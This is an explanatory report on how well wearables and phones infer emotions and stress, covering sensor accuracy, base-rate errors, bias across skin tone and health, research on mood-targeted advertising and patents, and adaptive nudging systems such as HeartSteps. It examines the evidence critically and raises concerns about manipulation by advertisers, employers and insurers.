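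The best models had an average AUC of 0.60 on later data from students they had already seen, 0.57 on students they had not seen, and 0.54 on a group from another year. Stress was the easiest of the four to predict for students the models had already seen, with an AUC of 0.63, but its AUC fell to 0.53 for the group from another year. The highest AUC for any feeling was 0.67, for anger.

Zhang and colleagues also tried predicting a student's answers from that student's earlier answers, without sensor data. The table gives the AUC for each approach, averaged over the three years.

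| Basis for the prediction | Stress | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day only | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fitbit and phone data | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The student's last answer | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The student's average answer over the past 24 hours | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A day of mood entries was a better predictor than all of the sensor data. A company that holds the office worker's mood log may therefore learn more from it than from the pulse recording. A privacy policy that protects sensor readings but treats typed-in moods as ordinary app data would leave the more revealing data less protected.

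Larger networks have not shown a clear advantage so far. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled Apple Watch and iPhone data from 11,894 people and tested several recent models on them, including reimplementations of Apple's and Google's. On 32 prediction tasks, five of them about mental well-being, the large pretrained models performed strongly, but carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, remained highly competitive. XGBoost also gave the best results for stress, arousal and valence on familiar students in *EmoPhone*. However, the *OpenMHC* models had to predict a person's characteristics from all of that person's recordings, not a feeling at a given moment as in *EmoPhone*.

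The most favourable results come from *FEEL*, a comparison of 19 datasets. One of these, Dapper, contains wristband data from 88 people over five days of ordinary life. The best models that Singh and colleagues tested on it reached F1 scores of 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for valence on people whose data the models had not been trained on. If those scores held up generally, the other studies would be too pessimistic.

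That is doubtful, because F1 depends heavily on how common each label is. If 90% of the moments in a dataset are pleasant, a program that labels every moment "pleasant" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is about 0.95. People do report mostly pleasant feelings in daily life, as the Toyota employees did. Valence also scored higher than arousal, which is suspicious because bodily signals track arousal better. Lopsided labels would explain at least part of this.

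The scores also come from the best of many models for each dataset, which favours lucky results. For valence, the best scores on the four datasets recorded entirely in daily life ranged from 0.41 to 0.94. Models transferred poorly between these datasets, and those trained on some and tested on another never exceeded an F1 of 0.49. Models trained on semi-realistic tasks, such as digital job interviews, did much better on daily-life data, reaching 0.88. This is the most encouraging transfer result in the comparison, but the same caution about common answers applies.

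### Do emotions have their own bodily patterns?

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about the fingerprints hypothesis, the idea that each emotion has its own bodily pattern. William James and Carl Lange argued in the 1880s that feelings follow from bodily changes, which suggests that different feelings should follow from different changes. Kunc and colleagues take the opposing view, that people construct emotions from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. On that view, fear can raise a person's pulse on one occasion and slow it on another.

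Reviews of the laboratory evidence have come to different conclusions. Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review of 134 publications found considerable specificity in autonomic responses to emotion, provided that researchers distinguish between subtypes of an emotion, such as sadness with and without crying. Singh and colleagues cite this review as evidence that emotional states correlate with particular autonomic activity. Siegel and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of 202 studies could not clearly distinguish emotions by their average patterns of bodily changes, and it found large differences between instances of the same emotion.

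The two reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. Kreibig compared the direction of changes reported in separate experiments and allowed for many subtypes of emotion. Siegel and colleagues statistically combined effect sizes and asked whether broad categories, such as anger and fear, could be told apart. Narrow kinds of emotional episode may have patterns that disappear when researchers average over everything people call fear. But an emotion model has to identify one person's emotion from a single half hour, and a difference between averages over many people is not enough for that, just as the average height difference between men and women does not reveal the sex of someone who is 170 centimetres tall.

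The wearable studies do not settle the dispute. Kunc and colleagues' models failed on new people, as the constructionist view predicts, but short windows and imperfect labels could cause the same failure even if every emotion had a distinct pattern. Even if Kreibig is right, a watch may not measure the signals that distinguish two emotions. Laboratories can record breathing, blood pressure and the electrical activity of the heart, while a watch records pulse and perhaps some sweat.

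The dispute matters for misuse mainly because it affects what vendors can honestly claim. A product that reports "activated" is based on well-established physiology, but one that reports "angry" or "afraid" from wrist data alone depends on a hypothesis that the largest of these reviews did not support.

### What a rare state does to a good model

Suppose a model is considerably better than any of the sensing models in *EmoPhone*. It correctly recognises 70% of stressed windows and 70% of windows without stress, for an AUC of about 0.7. An employer uses it on 100 staff for an eight-hour day, which gives 3,200 quarter-hour windows. Staff are stressed in 10% of them.

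| | Flagged as stressed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually stressed | 224 | 96 | 320 |
| Not stressed | 864 | 2,016 | 2,880 |
| Total | 1,088 | 2,112 | 3,200 |

The model flags 1,088 windows, of which 224 are right and 864 are wrong. The precision is:

$$P = \frac{224}{224+864} \approx 0.21$$

Calm windows outnumber stressed ones by nine to one, so even though the model is right 70% of the time, it produces more false flags on calm windows than there are stressed windows in total. About four out of five flags are therefore false. A program that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time.

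In a test set where half the windows are stressed, the same model would have a precision of 70%. Results from balanced datasets therefore translate badly to the workplace. In Kunc and colleagues' data, 48% of the labelled moments were intense, a far higher share than most people would report for a normal week. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the model would need to classify about 92% of the calm windows correctly while still detecting 70% of the stressed ones.

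Repeated measurement does not necessarily correct these errors, because many of them recur in the same people, for instance in someone who climbs stairs all day. A month of data would average out independent errors, so that staff who were stressed more often would stand out, but with recurring errors it would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A manager who singles out the ten people with the most stress flags would probably pick some who are under strain and some who are just physically active.

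The harm from these mistakes depends on how the estimates are used. An advertiser loses little by misjudging a mood, and weak estimates can still be profitable when applied to millions of people. The mistakes do much more harm to an employee who has to explain 20 false flags to a manager.

### Whose bodies the sensors misread

The estimates are also less accurate for some people than for others. Kunc and colleagues warn that PPG sensors can perform worse on darker skin, which absorbs more of the light the sensors rely on. They also had to exclude anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, because the pulse signal was too poor. Their results therefore don't show how well the models would work for people with obesity, who make up a large part of the adult population in many countries.

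Poor signals also change which measurements the estimate uses. Google's Body Response uses sweat and temperature alone when heart data are missing. A wearer whose pulse is hard to read would probably get more estimates made without heart data, with no indication of this on the screen.

Medication and illness can change the signals that wearable sensors measure. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart disease, slow the heart and weaken its response to stress, so a model that relies on the pulse could classify a frightened patient as calm. Comparing each reading with the wearer's own average corrects for a steady difference, but in the week when someone starts a new prescription, the software would register the change in heart rate as a change in arousal. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with cardiovascular disease or mental health disorders and advise such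 people not to use emotion recognition trained on healthy populations. An employer or advertiser that buys the estimates will usually not know who has these conditions.

Kunc and colleagues suggest pairing PPG with electrodermal activity, which does not depend on light. This would reduce the problem with skin tone, but the link between skin conductance and arousal is also unstable. It changed a lot between seasons in the Toyota study, and the researchers suspect that heat, humidity and clothing were the cause. If so, staff in a hot kitchen and staff in an air-conditioned office would not get comparable scores.

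The composition of the datasets makes it hard to say how large these biases are. About 81% of the original Garmin sample were women, and the average age was 22.5. In *OpenMHC*, 77% of participants were men and 82% were white. *EmoPhone* covers students at one university, and everyone in Kunc and colleagues' study had the same nationality and language. Siepe and colleagues found no meaningful effect of age, gender or depression at the start of the study on how well the watch's score matched felt stress, but the match was already so weak that these factors could hardly have weakened it further.

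## Using emotion estimates to target and time advertising

Even a weak emotion estimate may help a company choose which advert to show, whom to show it to, or when. To choose between two versions of an advert, the company needs sensor readings from a few dozen paid volunteers and none from the public. To choose an audience, it needs some record of how people usually feel. To choose when to show the advert, it needs a live signal from the person it hopes to sell to.

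Companies already sell tests that use sensors on volunteers. Advertisers sort people by inferred personality, but there is no good public evidence that they sort them by mood using wearable data. The public record contains patents, proposals and warnings about timing adverts by live readings of the wearer's body, but no working system.

### Choosing the advert

In a sensor test, volunteers watch or listen to versions of an advert while a device records their bodily reactions, and the client keeps the version that produced the strongest response. *Recognition of Advertisement Emotions with Application to Computational Advertising* (2019) describes such a test, using a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity. It also reports that experts and novices gave very similar emotional labels to 100 adverts. An advertiser therefore needs to label an advert only once, whereas a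 viewer's feelings change by the hour.

The best-known recent claim for such tests comes from *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023), which reported that heartbeats could separate hit songs from flops with 97% accuracy. Thirty-three people, paid $15 each, wore optical pulse sensors while listening to 24 recent songs. A streaming service had picked the songs, of which 13 were hits with more than 700,000 streams and 11 were flops. A commercial platform from Immersion Neuroscience, a company Zak co-founded, converted each listener's heart rate into a second-by-second score called immersion, which supposedly combines attention and emotional response.

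The volunteers' own ratings of songs they didn't already know did not predict which would be hits. Hits averaged 4.49 out of 10 and flops 4.48. Immersion was slightly higher for hits, at 4.17 against 4.10. A simple statistical model using immersion and one related measure correctly identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops. That is about 16 of the 24 songs, compared with 13 if every song were labelled a hit.

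The 97% accuracy was measured on artificial data. Twenty-four songs are too few to train most machine learning models, so the researchers used software to generate 10,000 artificial songs with the same statistical properties as the real ones. They trained the models on half of these and tested them on the other half. Researchers at Princeton University pointed out that both halves were generated from the same 24 songs, so the test songs closely resembled the training songs, an error known as data leakage. When the Princeton group corrected the error and tested the models on the original data, accuracy was little better than random.

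The winning model's make-up fits that diagnosis. Merritt and colleagues combined several methods, and the software gave 98% of the weight to one that labels a song by looking up the three most similar songs in the training data. This method performs very well when the training data contain near-copies of the test songs, but that is little evidence of how it would do on new songs. The model also got 23 of the 24 real songs right, but the artificial songs were made from those same 24, so this was not an independent test. The researchers acknowledged that they had no outside songs to test and that the model might be overfitted.

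The score itself is also in doubt. The neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch said in Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs* that immersion needs further scientific validation. The Princeton group noted that the paper uses "neural" and "brain" 70 times and "heart" or "cardiac" five times, although the only sensor measured heart activity.

This kind of test poses little threat to the public. The volunteers agree to a session of about an hour, and if the forecast is worthless, the client who bought it bears most of the loss. But Zak told Scientific American that as wearables get cheaper, the technology could passively monitor people and recommend music, films or television shows, and asked, "Who wouldn't want that?" He envisages an opt-in service with anonymised data. The people wearing the sensors would then be the customers, and the monitoring would no longer be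 limited to an hour.

### Choosing the audience

The strongest field evidence on psychological targeting concerns personality, which is fairly stable, rather than mood. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, but they could select by Likes, the pages and interests users had endorsed. The researchers had a database that matched millions of users' Likes with their scores on a personality questionnaire. In that database, for example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

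The first campaign sold beauty products to women in Britain. The researchers made adverts for extraverts and adverts for introverts, and showed each kind to both audiences for a week. In the second campaign, they did the same for a crossword app, with adverts for people high or low in openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. In the third, they promoted a bubble-shooting game to an audience they had found to be introverted, and compared the company's standard text with one written for introverts.

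The table pools the matched and mismatched groups in each campaign and gives the number of purchases or app installs per million people reached.

| Campaign | Matched advert | Mismatched or standard advert | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products (purchases) | 151 | 98 | 54% |
| Crossword app (installs) | 6,612 | 5,070 | 30% |
| Bubble game (installs) | 3,743 | 3,242 | 15% |

The relative gains are large, but in the beauty campaign the absolute gain was 53 purchases for every million women reached. Even so, the adverts for extraverts returned the retailer 410% on its spending when extraverts saw them and 219% when introverts did.

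The results were also less consistent than the totals suggest. Matching had no effect on clicks in the beauty campaign, and in the crossword campaign the gain in installs came almost entirely from people low in openness. The bubble game had no mismatched audience, so its tailored text may have done better because it was better written, though Matz and colleagues argue from supplementary analyses that this is not the whole explanation. That text, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", reads more like an appeal to a tired person than to an introverted one. It is the closest these campaigns came to matching an advert to a mood, but nobody checked whether the people who saw it had had a hard day.

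A more serious criticism applies to all three campaigns. *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) argues that their designs do not adequately control for other factors that could be linked to both the targeting and the sales. Within the chosen audience, Facebook's software shows an advert to the people it predicts will respond, not to a random sample. It predicts this separately for each advert, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) calls this "divergent delivery", demonstrates it in a real campaign, and warns marketers against treating platforms' comparisons of adverts as randomised experiments.

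Matz and colleagues replied in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software could in general distort field studies but was unlikely to have produced their pattern of results. The beauty campaign supports them, because each kind of advert did better with its own audience, and an advert that was simply better would have done better with both. But the researchers chose the audiences and Facebook chose who within them saw each advert, so the 54% figure is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size would be.

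Later work has moved towards politics and automation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes the sales pitch of Alexander Nix, chief executive of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who claimed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities before the company folded in 2018. Experiments since then have found that people judge political adverts matched to their personality to be somewhat more persuasive, which is a much milder result than a changed vote. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that telling people about the targeting does not remove the effect, so a label on the advert may not protect them much.

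Writing variants of an advert has also become cheap. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT used the personality scores of 297 people to write a separate advert for each of them, for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. An advertiser who wanted a different text for every mood would no longer need a copywriter to write each one.

Advertisers could use a long wearable record in place of Likes. The technical case for this is stronger than for reading a single moment, and McDuff and Thomson's four-week study found bodily differences between wearers with and without raised symptoms of depression or anxiety. Advertisers could also buy the mood entries that users type in, which were a better guide than the sensors in the Korean student data. EFF reports that many wearable makers share data for marketing, but nobody seems to have documented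 a broker building an audience from wearers' moods. If such an audience exists, the people in it would have little chance of finding out.

### Choosing the moment

Selling to people when they feel low became a public scandal in 2017, in a case that did not involve wearables. *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff had prepared for a large Australian bank. It described how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when users as young as 14 felt "insecure" or "worthless" or needed "a confidence boost". Facebook answered that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The document is evidence that staff presented this ability to a client, but it does not establish that anyone used it to buy adverts.

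Fortune (2019) covered reports that Amazon was developing a wearable that could read emotions, and speculated that product recommendations could change with the wearer's mood. Amazon declined to comment. In 2020 it released the Halo, a wristband with a feature called Tone that used the pitch and pace of wearers' voices to tell them how they came across. According to The Hacker News (2026), the phone processed the voice samples and then deleted them, which left Amazon no store of mood data to use for advertising. Amazon ended the Halo line in 2023.

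Fortune supported the commercial logic with a figure from the research firm Nielsen, that adverts which draw an emotional response gain 23% in sales volume. The figure compares different adverts, so it doesn't show whether the same advert sells better to a sad person than to a cheerful one, which an advertiser would need to know to time adverts by mood.

In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed some people a sad film clip and others a neutral one, and those who saw the sad clip offered far more money for a water bottle. The clip had just made them strongly sad, whereas a watch would have to pick up everyday sadness, which is hard to detect from the pulse because it is such a calm feeling.

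No published field experiment appears to have timed adverts by a wearer's emotion estimate. Researchers could easily run one by having software randomly show the advert or hold it back for a few hours whenever the model flagged a moment, then comparing sales between the two groups. This would avoid the problem that affected the Facebook campaigns, because chance and not a delivery algorithm would decide who saw the advert when. The effect of timing would probably differ between products, since someone under stress may be more open to a takeaway meal and less open to a pension plan.

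Patents cover parts of such a system. PhoneArena's *Google’s next big AI trick is figuring out what triggers your stress* describes a Google patent for software that combines wearable signals, such as heart rate and skin response, with an analysis of the phone's screen content to find out what causes the user stress. The stated aim is to help users, and the article calls the design privacy-friendly. Wareable's *Meta smartglasses could use heart rate data to deliver soothing music* describes a Meta patent that turns heart rate, breathing and other body data into a score for adjusting the audio a wearer hears.

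Biometric Update's *Meta patents suggest biometric data capture for personalized advertising* deals more directly with advertising. It reports the Financial Times's reading of an earlier group of Meta patents, one of which describes tracking facial expressions through a virtual reality headset to adapt media content. According to the Financial Times, Meta also intended to use biometric data for highly targeted adverts. Meta replied that its patents do not necessarily cover the technology in its products.

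### Why a weak estimate can still pay

Suppose that a moment of stress raises the chance that someone buys after seeing an advert from 1.0% to 1.5%. The 1.5% is invented, since nobody has published the real figure. Suppose also that people are stressed 10% of the time, and that a model correctly recognises 70% of stressed moments and 70% of the others, as in the workplace example. Shown at random moments, a million adverts would produce:

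$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.1 \times 0.015 + 0.9 \times 0.010) = 10{,}500 \text{ sales}$$

The advertiser now shows the adverts only at flagged moments, of which about 20.6% are truly stressed, as in the workplace example. Every advert has the basic 1.0% chance of a sale, and the stressed fifth have an extra half a percentage point:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.010 + 0.206 \times 0.005) \approx 11{,}030 \text{ sales}$$

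The advertiser sells 5% more, even though most of the flags are false. A false flag loses the advertiser almost nothing, because a calm person who sees the advert still buys at the usual rate. At a profit of $20 per sale, the 530 extra sales bring in about $10,600, or roughly a cent per advert. The scheme is profitable if the data and software cost less than that.

The next table repeats the calculation for better and worse models.

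| Share of stressed and of other moments the model gets right | Share of all moments flagged | Sales per million adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 10,500 |
| 60% | 42% | 10,714 |
| 70% | 34% | 11,029 |
| 90% | 18% | 12,500 |
| 100% | 10% | 15,000 |

The 60% row is nearest to what the best models in *EmoPhone* achieved with students they already had data on. That row gives a 2% gain, which few advertisers would notice but a platform that sells billions of adverts might want.

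The example leaves out some things that would shrink the gain. With the 70% model, the advertiser needs about 2.9 million moments to find a million flagged ones, which rules out small audiences. Some buyers would have bought the product later that evening anyway, so part of the increase is only earlier sales. If stress puts people off a product, targeting stressed moments would lower sales, although a company that noticed this could target unstressed moments instead.

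A platform could notice the effect on sales without asking anyone how they felt. In the example, the difference of 529 sales between a million timed and a million untimed adverts is more than three times what chance would typically produce. The platform therefore needs to show only that its stress score correlates with sales, not that it measures stress. Most purchases are rarer than in the example, however. At the beauty campaign's rate of about 125 purchases per million people, a company would need around 50 million people in each group to detect a 5% gain reliably, and only the largest platforms have audiences of that size.

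The 5% is a poor measure of how targeting affects the people who see the adverts. Of the million adverts shown at random, 100,000 reach stressed people, and stress accounts for 500 of the resulting sales. With the 70% model, about 206,000 reach stressed people, and stress accounts for about 1,030 sales. Total sales barely change, but purchases that people would not have made in a calmer moment roughly double. Whether that amounts to manipulation also depends, on some accounts, on what the product is and whether the buyer regrets it.

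### Meta's patent application

In December 2025 Meta applied for a US patent on a system that infers people's moods through the day, and the patent office published the application on 2 July 2026. According to The Hacker News, Meta has announced no such product. Several outlets mistook the application for a product or a granted patent. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026), for example, reports that Meta "has been granted" the patent.

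The Hacker News gives the fullest description of such a system. A device such as smart glasses, a phone, a watch, headphones or a smart speaker records the user's speech. Software transcribes it, and a model trained to detect mood analyses the words and the speaker's tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system labels each stretch of audio with an emotion, the time, the place and what the user was doing. Over a day or a month it builds a summary, such as "You sigh most frequently before bed". It can also show which words led to a label, such as the harsh phrase behind a label of anger.

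Body signals supplement the system's other data. Some versions add biometric and eye-tracking data, treating pupil size, blink rate and eye moisture as signs of stress or crying. Others add phone behaviour, including the posts a user views or likes. People's words and surroundings would help the system tell pleasant arousal from unpleasant, but they would also make the record much more intimate than skin conductance data alone.

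The application presents this partly as a fitness coach that eases off when the user seems discouraged. But of its 20 claims, which define what the patent would cover, the three that stand alone concern emotional analysis, and coaching appears only in claims that build on them. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) adds that the inputs include when users take their medication.

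Press accounts disagree on whether Meta's patent application mentions advertising. *Meta专利曝光AI情绪追踪可穿戴设备*, from the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, states that the application explicitly mentions using the data to target adverts. The Hacker News goes through the claims and figures and reports no such mention. MediaPost's headline, *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026), presents the connection as a possibility. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* describes the stated goal as selling a wearable that tailors workouts, and mentions adverts as the way Meta earns its money. The longer accounts outweigh DoNews' two-paragraph item, which quotes no passage from the application, so the advertising use is best treated as unconfirmed.

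Whether the patent mentions advertising matters less than the coverage suggests. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not commit the owner to build it, and leaving advertising out would not commit the owner to keep the data from advertisers. Meta's privacy policy for any eventual product would matter far more.

Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton told 404 Media that the company often files patents to disclose concepts it may or may not implement. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told reporters that the technology would be part of an effort to monitor people's whole lives and profit from adverts aimed at their emotional vulnerabilities. His warning is based on how Meta makes its money, not on evidence that it has built the system. The worry is still reasonable, because a log of moods with times and places is what a company would need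 to time adverts.

### What the makers promise

At present, device makers' own commitments largely determine whether data on wearers' moods reaches advertisers. The most explicit is Google's promise to keep Fitbit users' health data out of Google Ads. Apple's App Store rules forbid developers to use data from HealthKit, the iPhone's store of health readings, for advertising.

Under Meta's supplemental privacy policy for its headsets, parents cannot turn on eye tracking or the Natural Facial Expressions feature for a child's account. This keeps some of the most revealing sensors off for the youngest users, but the rule concerns what the headset collects and is not a general commitment about advertising.

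These commitments cover particular data held by particular companies, so an emotion estimate can fall outside all of them. Google's promise covers the alert that the office worker's watch raised at ten in the morning, for example, but does not bind the sleep app that the worker linked months ago. The app might hold heart rate readings from which someone other than Google could calculate a stress score. If the app's owner then sold adverts for sleeping pills on the evenings after bad days, the worker would see them even though Google had kept its promise.

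## Using emotion estimates to nudge behaviour, and when that is manipulation

A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter a choice, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. A well-timed message fits that definition, and data from a wearable can be used to time messages throughout the day. The advertiser in the earlier example followed a fixed rule, showing the advert whenever the model flagged stress. In a closed loop, the software also records what the wearer does after each message and uses that to adjust the next one.

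Companies seldom publish how their loops work, but health researchers do. Their systems, called just-in-time adaptive interventions, use recent data about a person to choose when to offer support and what kind.

### One turn of the loop

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the version they built for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Participants wear a Fitbit and choose five times of day at which a walking suggestion may arrive. Each time, the system goes through the same steps:

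1. The software collects the wearer's situation, including location, temperature, the last half hour's steps and yesterday's total.
2. It checks whether a message is acceptable at all. If the sensors suggest that the person is driving, it sends nothing.
3. It calculates a probability of sending and makes a random draw with that probability.
4. The phone shows a suggestion suited to the moment, or stays silent.
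5. The Fitbit counts steps over the next 30 minutes.
6. Overnight, the software uses the day's results to revise its estimate of when suggestions work.

HeartSteps does not use emotion estimates, although Liao and colleagues list stress among the things such a system should adapt to. A developer adding an emotion estimate would put it into the first step and leave the others unchanged.

The third step uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which action gains most in each situation. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them must divide the evening between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Let $s$ be the situation, and let $r(s,1)$ and $r(s,0)$ be the average reward in that situation with and without a message. The gain from sending is:

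$$g(s) = r(s,1) - r(s,0)$$

The reward in HeartSteps is the logarithm of the step count, so a gain of 0.10 means roughly 10% more steps. The software does not know the true gain. It has a best estimate $m$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a threshold $\eta$ that stands for the future cost of bothering the person now. It sends the message with the probability that the gain exceeds this cost:

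$$p = \Pr(g > \eta) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m$ is 0.10, $\sigma$ is 0.10 and $\eta$ is 0.05. The chance of a message is then 69%. A few weeks of data then give an estimated gain of only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Combining the old and new estimates, each weighted by its precision, gives an $m$ of 0.036 and a $\sigma$ of 0.045, and the chance drops to 38%. The random draw matters because the moments without a message show what the person would have done anyway. Liao and colleagues also keep the probability away from 0 and 1, so that there are always moments with and without a message to compare.

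The threshold exists because messages wear people out. Liao and colleagues warn that an algorithm built only to maximise the immediate reward may send too many, since each one tends to help now and do harm later. Their remedy is a running score called dosage:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + e_{t+1}$$

The term $e_{t+1}$ is 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the last decision time and 0 otherwise. With five decision times a day, one suggestion still counts for 0.77 a day later and 0.17 after a week. If a high dosage raised $\eta$ to 0.15 in the first example, the chance of a message would fall from 69% to 31%. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports that recently deployed systems of this kind also combine random draws from the estimated gain with features such as recent dosage.

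### Effects in trials, and how they fade

Researchers usually test these prompts in a micro-randomised trial, in which software randomly decides, at every decision time, whether a participant gets a message. Each person therefore serves as their own comparison many times. In the first HeartSteps study, 37 healthy but sedentary adults had five decision times a day for 42 days, which makes up to 7,770 random draws, each with a 30% chance of a suggestion. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a suggestion to walk added 59 steps in the next half hour, which is well under a minute of walking.

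The effect also shrank as the study went on. Liao and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, so they built dosage into the next version. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised trial with 93 students, also found a possible gain in steps that decreased over time. In another trial, with 108 heart patients, text messages raised steps in the following hour by 10% for Apple Watch wearers and 17% for Fitbit wearers. These figures are for the opening phase, and *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* places the gain in the first 30 days.

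Trials that compare groups of people give less clear results. Yang and colleagues reviewed 37 studies with 6,939 participants but could pool daily steps from only four randomised trials. The average gain was 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. In a Dutch trial, people with the adaptive app walked about 200 fewer steps a day than people with a plain step counter, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that adaptive prompts seem to work mainly when compared with weak alternatives. But an American trial found a gain of 489 steps even though its comparison group also had a Fitbit.

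Emotion estimates are supposed to improve the timing of nudges, but few trials isolate the value of good timing. A small trial in the review, with 20 people, compared well-timed exercise reminders with randomly timed ones and found no significant difference in exercise. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) tested timing more directly. Participants, mostly students, wore an electrocardiogram monitor. After a day of calibration, the software estimated the heart rate variability to expect from each person at each level of movement. It sent a prompt when variability had been clearly below that level in 13 of the last 28 minutes, and it also sent prompts at random times.

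In the first trial, with 60 people, each prompt started a minute of slow breathing, four seconds in and six seconds out. Perceived stress fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. In the second, with 50 people, participants focused on either their breath or an object, and stress fell by 0.07 points. In both trials, stress fell just as much after random prompts as after sensor-triggered ones, so using the sensor to time the prompts did not reduce stress further.

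Heart rate variability rose more after triggered prompts, both during the exercise and in the ten minutes after it. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues take this as a sign that the exercise helps most when the body is under strain. But variability that has been unusually low for a quarter of an hour tends to rise again on its own, and neither trial included triggered moments without an exercise, so part of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

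*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) pooled 22 of the 23 mental health studies it reviewed and found an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, about 56% of the people who received the intervention would end up better off than the average person who did not. An older review, *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)*, had reported 0.89 against other treatments. The two reviews cover different outcomes, but estimates often fall this much as a field moves from small early studies to more careful ones. The 2025 review also found benefits up to six months later, so the fading seen in step prompts may not apply to apps that teach a skill. However, only eight of its 23 studies adapted to the user's momentary state, and only one had a low risk of bias.

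### The same loop with another objective

Contextual bandits have moved between medicine and advertising. *From Ads to Interventions* traces them to a 1979 paper by the statistician Michael Woodroofe, who had clinical trials in mind. Interest grew decades later, when websites needed to choose which advert or news story to show each visitor, and health researchers then returned to the method. A developer can use the same mathematics for a different goal by replacing the reward $r$.

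| Who runs the loop | Reward | What the cost of bothering the wearer means |
|---|---|---|
| Health researcher | Steps in the next 30 minutes | The wearer tires of the app and stops walking more |
| Retailer | A purchase within the hour | Future sales lost when the wearer mutes the app |
| App maker | Minutes spent in the app | Cancelled subscriptions |
| Insurer | Lower expected claims | Customers who leave |
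| Employer | Shifts accepted or tasks finished | Resignations |

Only the first row describes a published system. The other rows show what a company would use instead, and there is no good public evidence that anyone runs them on emotion estimates.

Software can learn to target sadness without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a snack company earns $2 on each order and that each notification costs it 2 cents in future sales because some people switch notifications off. At an ordinary moment, a notification raises the chance of an order by half a percentage point, which is worth 1 cent, so the software learns not to send one. When the wearer feels low, a notification raises the chance by one and a half points, which is worth 3 cents, so the software learns to send one. The threshold that protects HeartSteps users from too many messages would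 therefore lead the snack company to save its messages for bad moments.

Health apps can drift in the same direction, because the outcomes designers want are slow to measure and they have to reward the algorithm for something quicker. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the reward is often a short-term stand-in, whose link to lasting health is a separate question. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial meant to cut salt intake, in which the algorithm sends reminders when the person is likely to open the app. This is sensible in a trial where researchers also measure the health outcome, but in a commercial app that doesn't measure it, nobody would notice when opening the app stopped being good for the user.

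Language models let the loop try a wider range of messages. Most bandit systems choose from a small, fixed set, according to *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), which combines a bandit with a language model to avoid that limit. Yang and colleagues' review includes a test in which GPT-4 wrote prompts for three fictional heart patients that scored higher than those of health professionals on appropriateness, engagement and expected effectiveness. A seller could use the same ability to reword a message when its effect fades.

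### Insurers, employers and AI coaches

Insurers mostly nudge with money. The American life insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that all its new policies would include a programme that gives discounts and gifts for healthy behaviour, including activity recorded by a wearable. Vitality, the company behind that programme, also offers members an Apple Watch for a small initial payment, then charges them more each month the less they move. RAND Europe found in 2018 that members on this plan had about a third more active days than comparable members without it. That is a larger gain than most prompts achieve, though people who expect to exercise have more reason to choose the plan. The monthly charge also stretches the definition of a nudge, because it makes inactivity more expensive.

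These schemes reward movement, and neither company is known to price policies on emotion estimates. Starting to do so would be a short step, because wellness programmes may already receive activity summaries, and stress scores arrive through the same connection. An insurer could reward members for doing a breathing exercise whenever their stress score rises. That sounds kind, but it would also give the insurer a record of how often each member's score rises.

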